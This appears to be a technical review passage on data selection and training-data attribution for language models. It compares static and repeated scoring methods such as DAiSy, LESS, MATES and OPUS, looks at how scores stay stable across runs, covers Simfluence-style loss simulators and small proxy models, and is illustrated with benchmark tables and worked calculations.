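Bergsma and colleagues' curve shows where in a run to put a batch of text, but choosing the texts requires a score for each one. Developers can calculate these scores once, before the main run (static selection), or update them as the model changes (repeated selection). The best repeated methods do better than static ones when both train on the same number of tokens, but some take so much computation that training on random text for the same computing time gives a better model. When a static score does worse, it is often unclear whether this is because the model has changed or because the score was inaccurate from the start.

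### A simple static score

In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) tested one of the simplest static methods. They converted every document in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, into an embedding (a list of 768 numbers that represents its content). They scored each document by how similar its embedding was to the average embedding of a set of benchmark questions. For each batch, the program read four times as much text as it needed and kept the highest-scoring quarter.

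With a 124-million-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 43.2 to 45.1 per cent and made training 14 per cent slower. With a 720-million-parameter model, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 51.6 per cent and training was only 3 per cent slower. The embeddings don't depend on the model, so developers can prepare them in advance and reuse them for other models.

Part of the improvement comes from specialization. The questions used to guide the selection came from five of the eight benchmarks, and the smaller model's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.89 to 3.00.

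### Pruning text by perplexity or EL2N

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text with separate language models, called reference models. One score was perplexity, the exponential of a text's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Another score was EL2N, averaged over a text's tokens. They kept the lowest-scoring, middle or highest-scoring part of the data and trained new 124-million-parameter models on it, always for 8,000 steps.

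Keeping examples from the middle of the range worked best for both scores. Keeping the middle half by perplexity improved the new model's test perplexity by 0.97 per cent over the full dataset, and keeping the middle 30 per cent improved it by 0.80 per cent. Pruning by EL2N never improved on the full dataset and did about as well as random pruning.

This comparison is unfair to EL2N because the perplexity scores came from a fully trained model with 52 billion parameters, while the EL2N scores came from a 124-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps. When Marion and colleagues calculated perplexity scores with 124-million-parameter models, the best result was about 2.2 per cent worse than with the 52-billion-parameter model. With half the data, EL2N was only about 1.3 per cent worse than perplexity from the 52-billion-parameter model. Perplexity's advantage may therefore come mostly from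 the larger reference model.

They also tested how early the scores become useful. With a reference model trained for 250 steps, it made little difference which part of the score range they kept. After 1,000 steps, the results followed much the same pattern as with fully trained reference models. Averaging EL2N over ten models made the pattern clearer but didn't improve the best result. The reference models trained on different text from the text they scored, so the experiment tested early scores from another run.

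The result here also depends on which outcome is measured. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the models pretrained on the middle 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the data, ranked by EL2N, were all slightly more accurate than the model pretrained on all of it (78.3 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 78.2).

A more recent test suggests that difficulty is a poor guide even when the scores are up to date. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (*OPUS*, 2026) repeatedly selected the texts with the highest perplexity under the current model. On FineWeb, average benchmark accuracy was 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than with random selection in all four combinations of model and optimizer. On a subset already filtered for educational quality, the method matched random selection for one model and beat it by 0.35 points for another. They didn't test selecting texts with mid-range perplexity, which had worked best for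 Marion and colleagues.

### LESS: several checkpoints, one selection

Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task. LESS starts with a short warm-up run on a small random part of the data and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes every candidate's gradient, adjusts it for the Adam optimizer and compresses it. It also computes and compresses the gradients of a few validation examples from the target task, but without the Adam adjustment. It then compares the candidate and validation gradients by cosine similarity, their dot product divided by both lengths, so the length of a candidate's gradient doesn't affect its score. As in TracIn's checkpoint version, LESS adds up the similarities from all the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. Although it scores each example at several checkpoints, it selects data only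 once, before the main fine-tuning run.

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* tested this kind of score by selecting 1,000 examples for a mathematics test from a pool of 5,000 school mathematics problems and 5,000 general instructions. The 1,000 highest scorers, all short mathematics problems, gave an accuracy of 26.3 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for a random 1,000. When the researchers used the same scores but required equal numbers from both sources and a range of lengths, accuracy rose to 55.3 per cent. The scores therefore contained useful information, but selecting purely by rank made the subset too narrow.

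### MATES: a new selection every 10,000 steps

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, update their scores during pretraining. They train the model on random text for the first 10,000 steps, then repeat the following cycle:

1. Take a held-out text, train a copy of the current model on it for one step, and measure how much the loss on a reference task falls. Repeat this for 80,000 texts in the first cycle and 20,000 in each later one.
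2. Fine-tune BERT, which is much smaller than the main model, to predict these changes from the texts alone.
3. Use BERT's predictions to score the training pool, and draw 20 per cent of it at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen.
4. Train the main model on the selected texts for 10,000 steps.

The measured influence of text $x$ at step $t$ is

$$I_t(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_t^{+x})$$

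where $\theta_t^{+x}$ stands for the parameters after one step on $x$. If the reference loss falls from 3.500 to 3.498, the influence is 0.002. This is the same immediate effect that TracIn estimates with a dot product, but MATES measures it directly.

The reference task was LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage. Yu and colleagues trained each model on 25 billion tokens and tested it on nine other tasks. Average accuracies in per cent were:

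| Selection method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.6 | not tested |
| DsDm (influence estimates from a fixed model) | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| QuRating (quality ratings learned from GPT-3.5) | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| SemDeDup (removal of near-duplicates) | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 47.5 |

MATES did best at both model sizes, but removing near-duplicates once gave more than half of MATES's gain over random selection. LESS gained only 0.1 points, although scoring and training together took almost 39 times as much computation as training on random text. MATES increased total computation by 28 per cent for the smaller model and 13 per cent for the larger one.

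### Are the gains larger than the errors?

Yu and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points for each average, which is as large as the gains. This figure appears to be too high. It is about the size of the error on a typical single task, but averaging nine tasks should reduce the error. For random selection at 410 million parameters, the errors on the nine tasks range from 0.5 to 2.0 points. If they are independent, the error of the average is

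$$\frac{1}{9}\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.0^2 + 1.3^2 + 1.7^2 + 2.0^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.1^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 0.45$$

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.63. The gain of 1.3 points is about twice that, and the larger model's gain of 1.1 points is about 1.7 times that. Both models answered the same questions, so the true standard error of the difference is probably smaller.

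These errors reflect only the limited number of test questions. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change its accuracy, and Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. However, the larger model improved on all nine tasks, which makes a chance result less likely.

### OPUS: a new selection at every step

OPUS scores a fresh group of candidate texts at each training step. It first adjusts each text's gradient in the way the optimizer would, which gives the update $u_t(z)$ that the text would cause. It then compares this update with the average gradient $v_t$ of a set of target texts and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the texts $C_t$ already chosen for the batch:

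$$U_t(z) = \eta_t\, u_t(z) \cdot v_t - \eta_t^2\, u_t(z) \cdot \sum_{z' \in C_t} u_t(z')$$

This resembles the second-order credit in In-Run Data Shapley, but it leaves out the curvature. The program draws texts at random, favouring those with higher scores, because always taking the highest-scoring ones could make the selection depend on noise in one small batch of target texts.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, using either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer. They compared OPUS with five static filters and with GREATS, an earlier method that also selects at every step but computes its scores as if training used plain SGD. Average accuracies on ten benchmarks in per cent were:

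| Model and optimizer | Random | Best static filter | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.20 | 39.41 | 40.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 40.74 | 39.23 | 41.75 |
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 40.38 | 39.67 | 41.43 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.43 | 39.25 | 41.01 |

OPUS was ahead in all four settings, though only by 0.05 points in the first. GREATS did worse than random selection in three of the four, so updating scores at every step doesn't help if the scores are poor.

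The gain for GPT-2 XL with Muon comes mostly from one test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, where each question has two possible answers. OPUS raised accuracy on it from 36.5 to 48.1 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent that guessing would give on average. Without this test, the average gain over random selection falls from 1.46 to 0.34 points. The result for GPT-2 Large with AdamW is more convincing because the gain on the other nine tests is about 2.2 points.

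OPUS also differs from the static filters in what it selects for, as well as in how often it scores the data. It used target texts that resembled the benchmark questions, while several of the filters looked for general or educational quality. This difference can't fully explain OPUS's advantage, because GPT-2 XL also did better with OPUS on six benchmarks that hadn't guided the selection. It averaged 40.1 per cent on them, compared with 39.1 for the best static filter and 38.1 for random selection.

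### What repeated scoring costs

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues report that OPUS adds only 4.7 per cent more computation. When Fan and Jaggi ran it on their 124-million-parameter model, each step took between 4.35 and 7.3 times as long as normal. Part of the difference probably comes from training sequence length, because OPUS scores only the first 512 tokens of each candidate. The original experiments used sequences of 6,144 or 24,576 tokens, so OPUS scored about 8 or 2 per cent of each one. Fan and Jaggi used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so it scored a quarter of each, and a larger share when they scored short documents separately.

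They also tested MATES, which gave a lower loss on benchmark text than random selection after training on the same number of tokens (3.44 compared with 3.52). But this took 76.8 GPU-hours, compared with 28.8 for random selection. After 28.8 GPU-hours, the loss was 3.57 with MATES and 3.63 with OPUS, so random selection gave the lowest loss of the three for the same GPU time.

MATES should compare more favourably on larger models, because scoring the pool with BERT takes the same computation whatever the size of the main model. Yu and colleagues report that selection made up 22 per cent of total computation at 410 million parameters and 12 per cent at 1 billion.

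DAiSy, Fan and Jaggi's own method, updates scores with much less computation. It computes gradient alignment only for texts the model is already training on, and uses the results to fit a linear formula that predicts a document's score from its embedding. DAiSy can then score new documents without running the language model on them. When it read four times as much text as it needed, training took 17 per cent longer for the 124-million-parameter model and 6 per cent longer for the 720-million-parameter one.

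The table compares DAiSy with the static similarity score, using the same embeddings and benchmark questions. Average accuracies in per cent were:

| Share of text kept | 124 million, static | 124 million, DAiSy | 720 million, static | 720 million, DAiSy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (random selection) | 43.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 1 in 4 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| 1 in 16 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 53.8 |
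| 1 in 64 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.8 | 54.1 |

When the program keeps a quarter of the text, the static score provides most of the benefit. Updating matters more when the selection is stricter. However, DAiSy learns from gradients and the static score doesn't, so its advantage could come from better information as well as newer information.

### Old scores or poor scores?

To isolate the effect of the scores' age, an experiment must change only when the program computes them, and keep the target, selection rule and scoring method the same. The earlier experiment on when to select data doesn't do this, because it always scored texts with the current model.

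Yu and colleagues came closer to answering this question by comparing MATES, which updates its influence model during training, with frozen models built from measurements at step 10,000 or step 50,000 of a run on random text. The frozen models' predictions always had a Spearman correlation below 0.5 with the influence measured at different checkpoints, while the updated model's correlation reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. Selecting data with the frozen models also lowered accuracy, especially early in training.

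But the updated model was trained on more measurements, since each cycle continued from the previous version of BERT and added 20,000 new ones. If the frozen model from step 10,000 was already below 0.5 at that step, its predictions were inaccurate even when its measurements were new. Older measurements also seem to have remained somewhat useful, since at step 40,000, continuing from the previous version took less than half as many new measurements as starting again from the original BERT.

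A text's rank could change a lot between checkpoints. Out of 80,000 texts, the most influential one at step 10,000 was around 6,400th at step 20,000, and one of the top two at step 20,000 was around 23,000th at step 30,000. Another stayed in the top 500 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Yu and colleagues chose these examples because they had ranked near the top at one checkpoint, and noise alone would make such texts fall at the next measurement.

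Updating the selection more often didn't help. Between steps 40,000 and 50,000 of the 410-million-parameter run, Yu and colleagues tried updating it every 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 steps, and average accuracy was 45.8, 45.7 and 45.6 per cent respectively. In the later part of training, a score could evidently be several thousand steps old without measurably reducing accuracy.

*BLISS* (2025) tries to account for how the language model changes during training, while scoring the data only once. It trains a scoring model together with a small stand-in for the language model, so that the scores reflect how the stand-in changes as it learns. The trained scoring model then rates the whole dataset before the main training run.

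The clearest measurements of how scores age come from fine-tuning. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* scored candidates using their gradients from step 80 of a warm-up run and the validation gradient from step 120, then compared these scores with fully updated ones. The Spearman correlation was between 0.952 and 0.991, but 10 to 22 per cent of the examples in the top tenth by updated score were missing from the top tenth by the older score. Many examples score close to the cut-off, so small changes can move them across it.

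In one of these runs, the overlap between the old and updated top tenths fell from 86 per cent after 40 steps to 69 per cent after 240. Scores from earlier in training went out of date faster. After 80 steps, the overlap was 60 per cent for gradients from step 40, compared with 74 per cent for gradients from step 80. The overlap may be even lower in a true forecast, because these comparisons always used an up-to-date validation gradient.

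After 40 steps, recomputing the gradients of only the top 30 per cent of candidates recovered the exact top tenth by updated score. With quotas for source and length, this partial update gave 51.0 per cent accuracy on the mathematics test, compared with 55.3 per cent for a full update. Accuracy varied across retraining runs on an identical selection with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost by using some old scores. The loss is much smaller than the 29-point difference that the quotas made with fully updated scores.

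Fan and Jaggi varied the age of the information more directly by changing how quickly DAiSy reduces the weight of old scores. They limited the training pool to 10 billion tokens, so a run of 33.6 billion tokens had to repeat documents. At the slowest setting, a score lost half its weight after about 2,800 steps. DAiSy kept choosing the same documents, and the model overfitted after about 20 billion tokens. Using only the newest scores avoided this but made the predictions less accurate. The best result came when scores lost half their weight after about 26 steps. They ran each setting only once, and the repetition made old scores unusually misleading, because a document that was useful the first time the model trained on it was much less useful the sixteenth time.

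## Can other training runs supply the forecast?

An early score goes out of date because later training changes what the model can gain from an example. Developers often train on the same data several times, so they can use completed runs to see what usually happens later in training. This helps more when an example's value is similar across runs.

### Influence in two runs on the same data

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell apart two handwritten characters. One task used 1,000 zeros and ones from MNIST, and the other used about 800 images of the letters A and B from a collection called CoMNIST. They changed either the random starting parameters or the order of the data, and kept everything else fixed. For each of 200 test images, they scored the influence of every training image and compared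 the scores from pairs of runs. The average Spearman correlations were:

| Score | MNIST, new starting parameters | MNIST, new data order | CoMNIST, new starting parameters | CoMNIST, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| TracIn, step by step | 0.693 | 0.432 | 0.650 | 0.497 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.953 |

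Leave-one-out effects from one run barely predicted those in another. TracIn scores computed from checkpoints agreed much better across runs, especially when the runs differed only in data order, which this version of TracIn doesn't take into account.

Agreement between runs doesn't make a score accurate. Ranking the images by file name, for example, would give the same order in every run. The leave-one-out effects in these experiments changed almost completely from run to run, so a score that stayed nearly the same can't have predicted them well in every run.

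These tasks are an extreme case because the characters are easy to tell apart. Removing one image hardly changes the loss on any single test image, and random differences between training runs can easily be larger than that change. An average validation loss should vary somewhat less between runs. But *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all test examples share the same training run, so their random errors are correlated and don't fully cancel in the average.

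The starting parameters may matter more than the composition of the batches. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the starting parameters caused more of the variation in influence estimates, and that the estimates became less reliable as models became more complex.

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT with three random seeds on SST-2, a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews. For each run's model, they ranked the sentences by memorization, an influence-function estimate of how much removing a sentence would lower the model's confidence in that sentence's own label. The three rankings agreed almost perfectly, with Spearman correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

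The models in this experiment could differ much less from one another because they all started from the same pretrained parameters, and Zheng and Jiang trained only the last two of the six transformer layers and the final classification layer. The score also measures a sentence's effect on itself, which is probably easier to estimate than its effect on other sentences. The result shows that some rankings can be very stable in fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that effects on validation loss are also very stable.

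### What averaging over runs can achieve

One response to unstable scores is to average them over several runs. Suppose an example's value in each run is the sum of a part that is the same in every run and a random part that is different each time. If the values in two single runs have a Pearson correlation of $r$, and the random parts are independent and equally variable, the average over $k$ past runs has a correlation with the value in a new run of

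$$\rho_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}$$

| Correlation between two runs | Average of 1 run | Average of 5 runs | Average of 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The limit is $\sqrt{r}$, because past runs can't predict the random part of the next one, however many there are. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few runs unless $r$ is very low, in which case even the limit is poor.

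Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged scores over two separate groups of 20 models and compared the averages. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between the averages was 0.936 for TracIn from checkpoints and 0.130 for leave-one-out effects. For pairs of single models that differed in both starting parameters and data order, the correlations were 0.746 and 0.050. On CoMNIST, the averaged leave-one-out effects still didn't agree at all. Predicting a single new run would be harder than these figures suggest, since they compare one average with another.

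Averaging over training runs takes a lot of computation. Ten runs may be reasonable for a small image classifier, as with GraNd and EL2N, but not for a large language model.

An average can also hide large effects in individual runs. Suppose training without an example always gives a validation loss of 2.0, while training with it gives 1.8 in half of all runs and 2.2 in the other half. The example's average effect is zero, even though it changes the loss by 0.2 in every run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the training data changes the whole distribution of outcomes. *f-INE* (2025) also found large differences in influence scores between seeds, and it includes training randomness in its definition of influence.

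### Difficulty is steadier than influence

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same small network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several measures of how hard each photograph was, including forgetting scores and, at epoch 20, GraNd and EL2N. Averaged across runs, the measures agreed fairly well, and a single dimension accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation among them. Calculating several scores therefore adds less information than one might expect. GraNd and EL2N also tended to shift together from run to run, so their agreement within one run isn't independent confirmation that either is right.

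The positions of individual photographs were less certain. Even when every score was averaged over five runs, the median change in rank between two such averages was 3 to 10 per cent of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000), depending on the score. When the researchers split the dataset in half by score, 5 to 20 per cent of the photographs moved from one half to the other. Harder photographs generally varied more between runs, which is a problem for pruning methods that keep the hardest ones.

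These changes are compatible with high correlations. If two sets of scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of examples above the median in one set and below it in the other is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between forgetting scores from two groups of five runs, and 0.89 between single runs. Those correlations would correspond to shares of about 6 per cent and 15 per cent.

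Changing the architecture caused further shifts that were too large to be random. For most of the scores, eight photographs were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error. Paul and colleagues still used EL2N scores from one architecture to prune data successfully for another, presumably because pruning only requires most of the selected group to stay the same.

### Simulating a planned run

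An average over past runs treats the order of the training data as noise, but a developer can decide the order of a new run in advance. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, use the planned order to predict how the loss on a test example will change at every step. If $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$, their simulator predicts the loss from its previous value:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\, L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i$$

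The simulator gives each training example $i$ two coefficients, $A_i$ for an effect proportional to the current loss and $B_i$ for a fixed change. It learns them from past runs by minimizing the squared error of its predictions, with a penalty on large coefficients. This requires only the recorded losses and batch contents, not gradients.

In the thermometer example, every training step cuts the validation loss to a quarter, so both readings have $A = 0.25$ and $B = 0$. From a starting loss of 50, the simulator predicts losses of 12.50, 3.13 and 0.78 after the three steps. Skipping the step on reading A gives a predicted final loss of 3.13, and skipping both steps on reading B gives 12.50. The predicted leave-one-out effects are therefore 2.34 and 11.72, which match the true effects exactly. In-Run Data Shapley ranked the two readings in the wrong order.

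The simulator contains a simplified version of the propagation product. If replacing an example at step $s$ changes the test loss by $d$, the predicted change at the end is

$$d \times \alpha(c_{s+1}) \times \alpha(c_{s+2}) \times \cdots \times \alpha(c_T)$$

One can calculate this before the run starts, since it depends only on the planned batches and the learned coefficients. But the product is a single number for each test example, so it scales the effects of all training examples in a batch equally. If examples A and B from the earlier two-parameter model were in the same batch, the simulator couldn't reproduce the reversal in their ranking.

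### How accurate are the simulations?

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models 32 times on each task. They fitted the simulator on 20 of these runs, used two to set the strength of the penalty, and tested the simulator on the other ten. For two of the tasks, COPA (choosing the more plausible of two sentences) and RTE (deciding whether one text follows from another), each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100 for four epochs. The table shows the results for T0, a model with 3 billion parameters, when fine-tuning changed only a small number of its parameters.

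| Method | COPA, squared error | COPA, Spearman | RTE, squared error | RTE, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, gradients from every step | 5.79 | 0.469 | 3.73 | 0.034 |
| Simfluence with fixed changes only | 2.51 | 0.786 | 3.10 | 0.543 |
| Full Simfluence | 1.50 | 0.886 | 0.82 | 0.887 |

The squared error covers every step of training. TracIn did worst even though the researchers rescaled its predictions to fit the true losses as closely as possible. Simfluence was less accurate when fine-tuning changed all the parameters, with Spearman correlations of 0.63 and 0.81 for T0 and between 0.38 and 0.57 for T5, another language model.

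These correlations compare the predicted and actual order of the test examples by final loss, so they don't measure how well the simulator ranks training examples. If some test examples are always harder than others, a simulator can get much of this order right without estimating any training example's effect. The main comparisons don't include a forecast that repeats each test example's average loss in past runs, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the planned training data.

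A later study, *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this order can be easy to predict. It tested similar forecasts on Pythia models. With the 410-million-parameter model, even TracIn had a Spearman correlation of 0.963 with the final order for translation between German and English, but −0.089 on a sentiment task.

### Examples that no past run has used

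Simfluence can't simulate a run that contains new training examples, because it has no coefficients for them. It needs at least two past training steps on every example, which could come from two epochs of one run or one epoch of two runs. The method assumes that past runs are available, but Guu and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining large language models is an exception, since a single run may take months.

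GPTfluence, a method by Chai and colleagues, removes the need for separate coefficients. It uses a pretrained language model to convert the training and test examples into embeddings and learns to calculate the coefficients from these, so it can make predictions about examples it wasn't trained on. It also uses the losses from several previous steps instead of just one.

They collected more than 350 runs on five tasks, using models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. When the models trained on a mixture of tasks with written instructions, the average Spearman correlations for the final losses were:

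| Model size | TracIn | Simfluence | GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.421 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
| 1 billion | 0.451 | 0.737 | 0.900 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.707 | 0.880 | 0.981 |

When the models trained on one task at a time, GPTfluence was hardly better than Simfluence by this measure (0.933 compared with 0.931), though it predicted the losses during training more accurately. Like the Simfluence results, these correlations compare test examples. They also come only from fine-tuning.

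A simulator that adds up separate contributions can't capture some effects. Guu and colleagues give the example of a text that says Paris is in France, followed later by one that says France is in Europe. Together they may teach the model that Paris is in Europe, though neither would alone. Simfluence can represent examples that replace each other, but not examples that are useful only in combination.

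### Small models as substitutes

For pretraining, a more realistic source of completed runs is a much smaller model, called a proxy. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from a single source each, such as Wikipedia, and four came from data selection methods. They then checked whether datasets that gave a low test loss in the small models also did so in the largest ones.

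The losses were usually highly correlated, even for 57-million-parameter proxies that used 175 times less training compute than the largest models. On some tests, the proxies' predictions were useful even though their answers were no more accurate than guesses. The 40-million-parameter proxies, with 370 times less compute, were less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of question answering. Agreement on individual test questions was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but lower for SQuAD.

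These comparisons concern the effects of whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues also scored individual training photographs by applying TRAK, an approximation to influence functions, to image classifiers of different sizes. They then used the scores to predict the losses of large models trained on random subsets of the data. For ImageNet, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 when the scores came from the large model and 0.19 when they came from a model 1,000 times smaller.

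The small model's scores were therefore nearly as good as the large model's, but neither set was accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy to weak scoring methods and randomness in retraining. A more accurate method might reveal differences between small and large models that these scores are too crude to show.

Data selection was more sensitive to the size of the proxy. Khaddaj and colleagues used influence estimates from proxy language models with at least 125 million parameters to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected data always gave much better results than random data, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the target model's.

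### A learning rate can reverse the ranking

Proxy runs can also give the wrong answer because of their training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a large web dataset called DCLM and on a version filtered more strictly for repetitive text, using two similar learning rates. The original dataset gave better results than the stricter version at the lower rate but worse results at the higher one.

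They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a dataset, $g_{\text{val}}$ the validation gradient, and $H_{\text{val}}$ the curvature of the validation loss. The step lowers the validation loss by approximately

$$\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\, g$$

The first term is gradient alignment, and the second is the progress lost to curvature. The second term contains the square of the learning rate, so it becomes negligible when the rate is very small.

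Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature value $g^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\, g$ of 400, while B has an alignment of 8 and a curvature value of 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and a step on B by 0.0080. At 0.02, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B is better.

Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets that differed in their mixture of sources, quality filtering and removal of duplicates. For the larger models, they tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, because development teams normally do this before a full-scale run.

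At the standard learning rate, rankings of recipes from three kinds of small model had Spearman correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from the large version of GPT-2. At rates below 0.0001, the correlations exceeded 0.92. The correlation between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was above 0.95 at the low rate. Choosing a recipe from standard proxy runs could raise the larger model's validation loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best recipe.

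This is encouraging for gradient alignment, because at a very low learning rate the ranking depends mainly on alignment. But the proxies were complete training runs of many thousands of steps, and the researchers ranked the recipes by final loss, so the experiment didn't test whether alignment measured once near the start would give the same ranking.

Their mathematical result is also narrower than the experiment, because it covers random feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only the weights that follow. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, the dataset that works better for it will very likely also work better for an infinitely wide model. Extending this to a tuned language model is an interpretation, supported by experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters that saw each text once.

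The ranking covers whole datasets, not single examples. A recipe's loss reflects a huge number of texts, so many of their peculiarities cancel out. A proxy can therefore identify the better of two recipes without correctly ranking the texts inside either one.

### Forecasting the run itself

A forecasting model can also learn from past runs how to interpret the first part of a new run. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether a run's history contains useful information that its current state doesn't. They trained 1,560 small networks to learn mathematical functions from 13 families, for up to 240 epochs. After 12, 24 and 48 epochs, they predicted each network's final error. To forecast the runs on each family, they used models trained on 1,000 runs from the other 12.

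The simplest forecast assumed that the validation error would stay where it was. Another used the latest measurements from the run, and a third used a compact summary of all measurements so far. The average errors of the forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, were:

| Forecast based on | Epoch 12 | Epoch 24 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, unchanged | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
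| Latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, forecasts based on the history were about 30 per cent better than those based on the current validation error. After 48 epochs, a fifth of the way through the longest runs, there was no detectable difference. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the current state still contains little information about the outcome, although they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

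A separate experiment tested predictions of how well a network would learn a new task during the next 100 training steps. A summary of the network's training history didn't improve on detailed measurements of the current network. The experiment included only six training histories, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Both experiments forecast the future of a whole network and don't estimate the value of individual training examples. Their measurements can't distinguish between two examples in the same run, so even an accurate forecast of the final error wouldn't show which examples had raised or lowered it.
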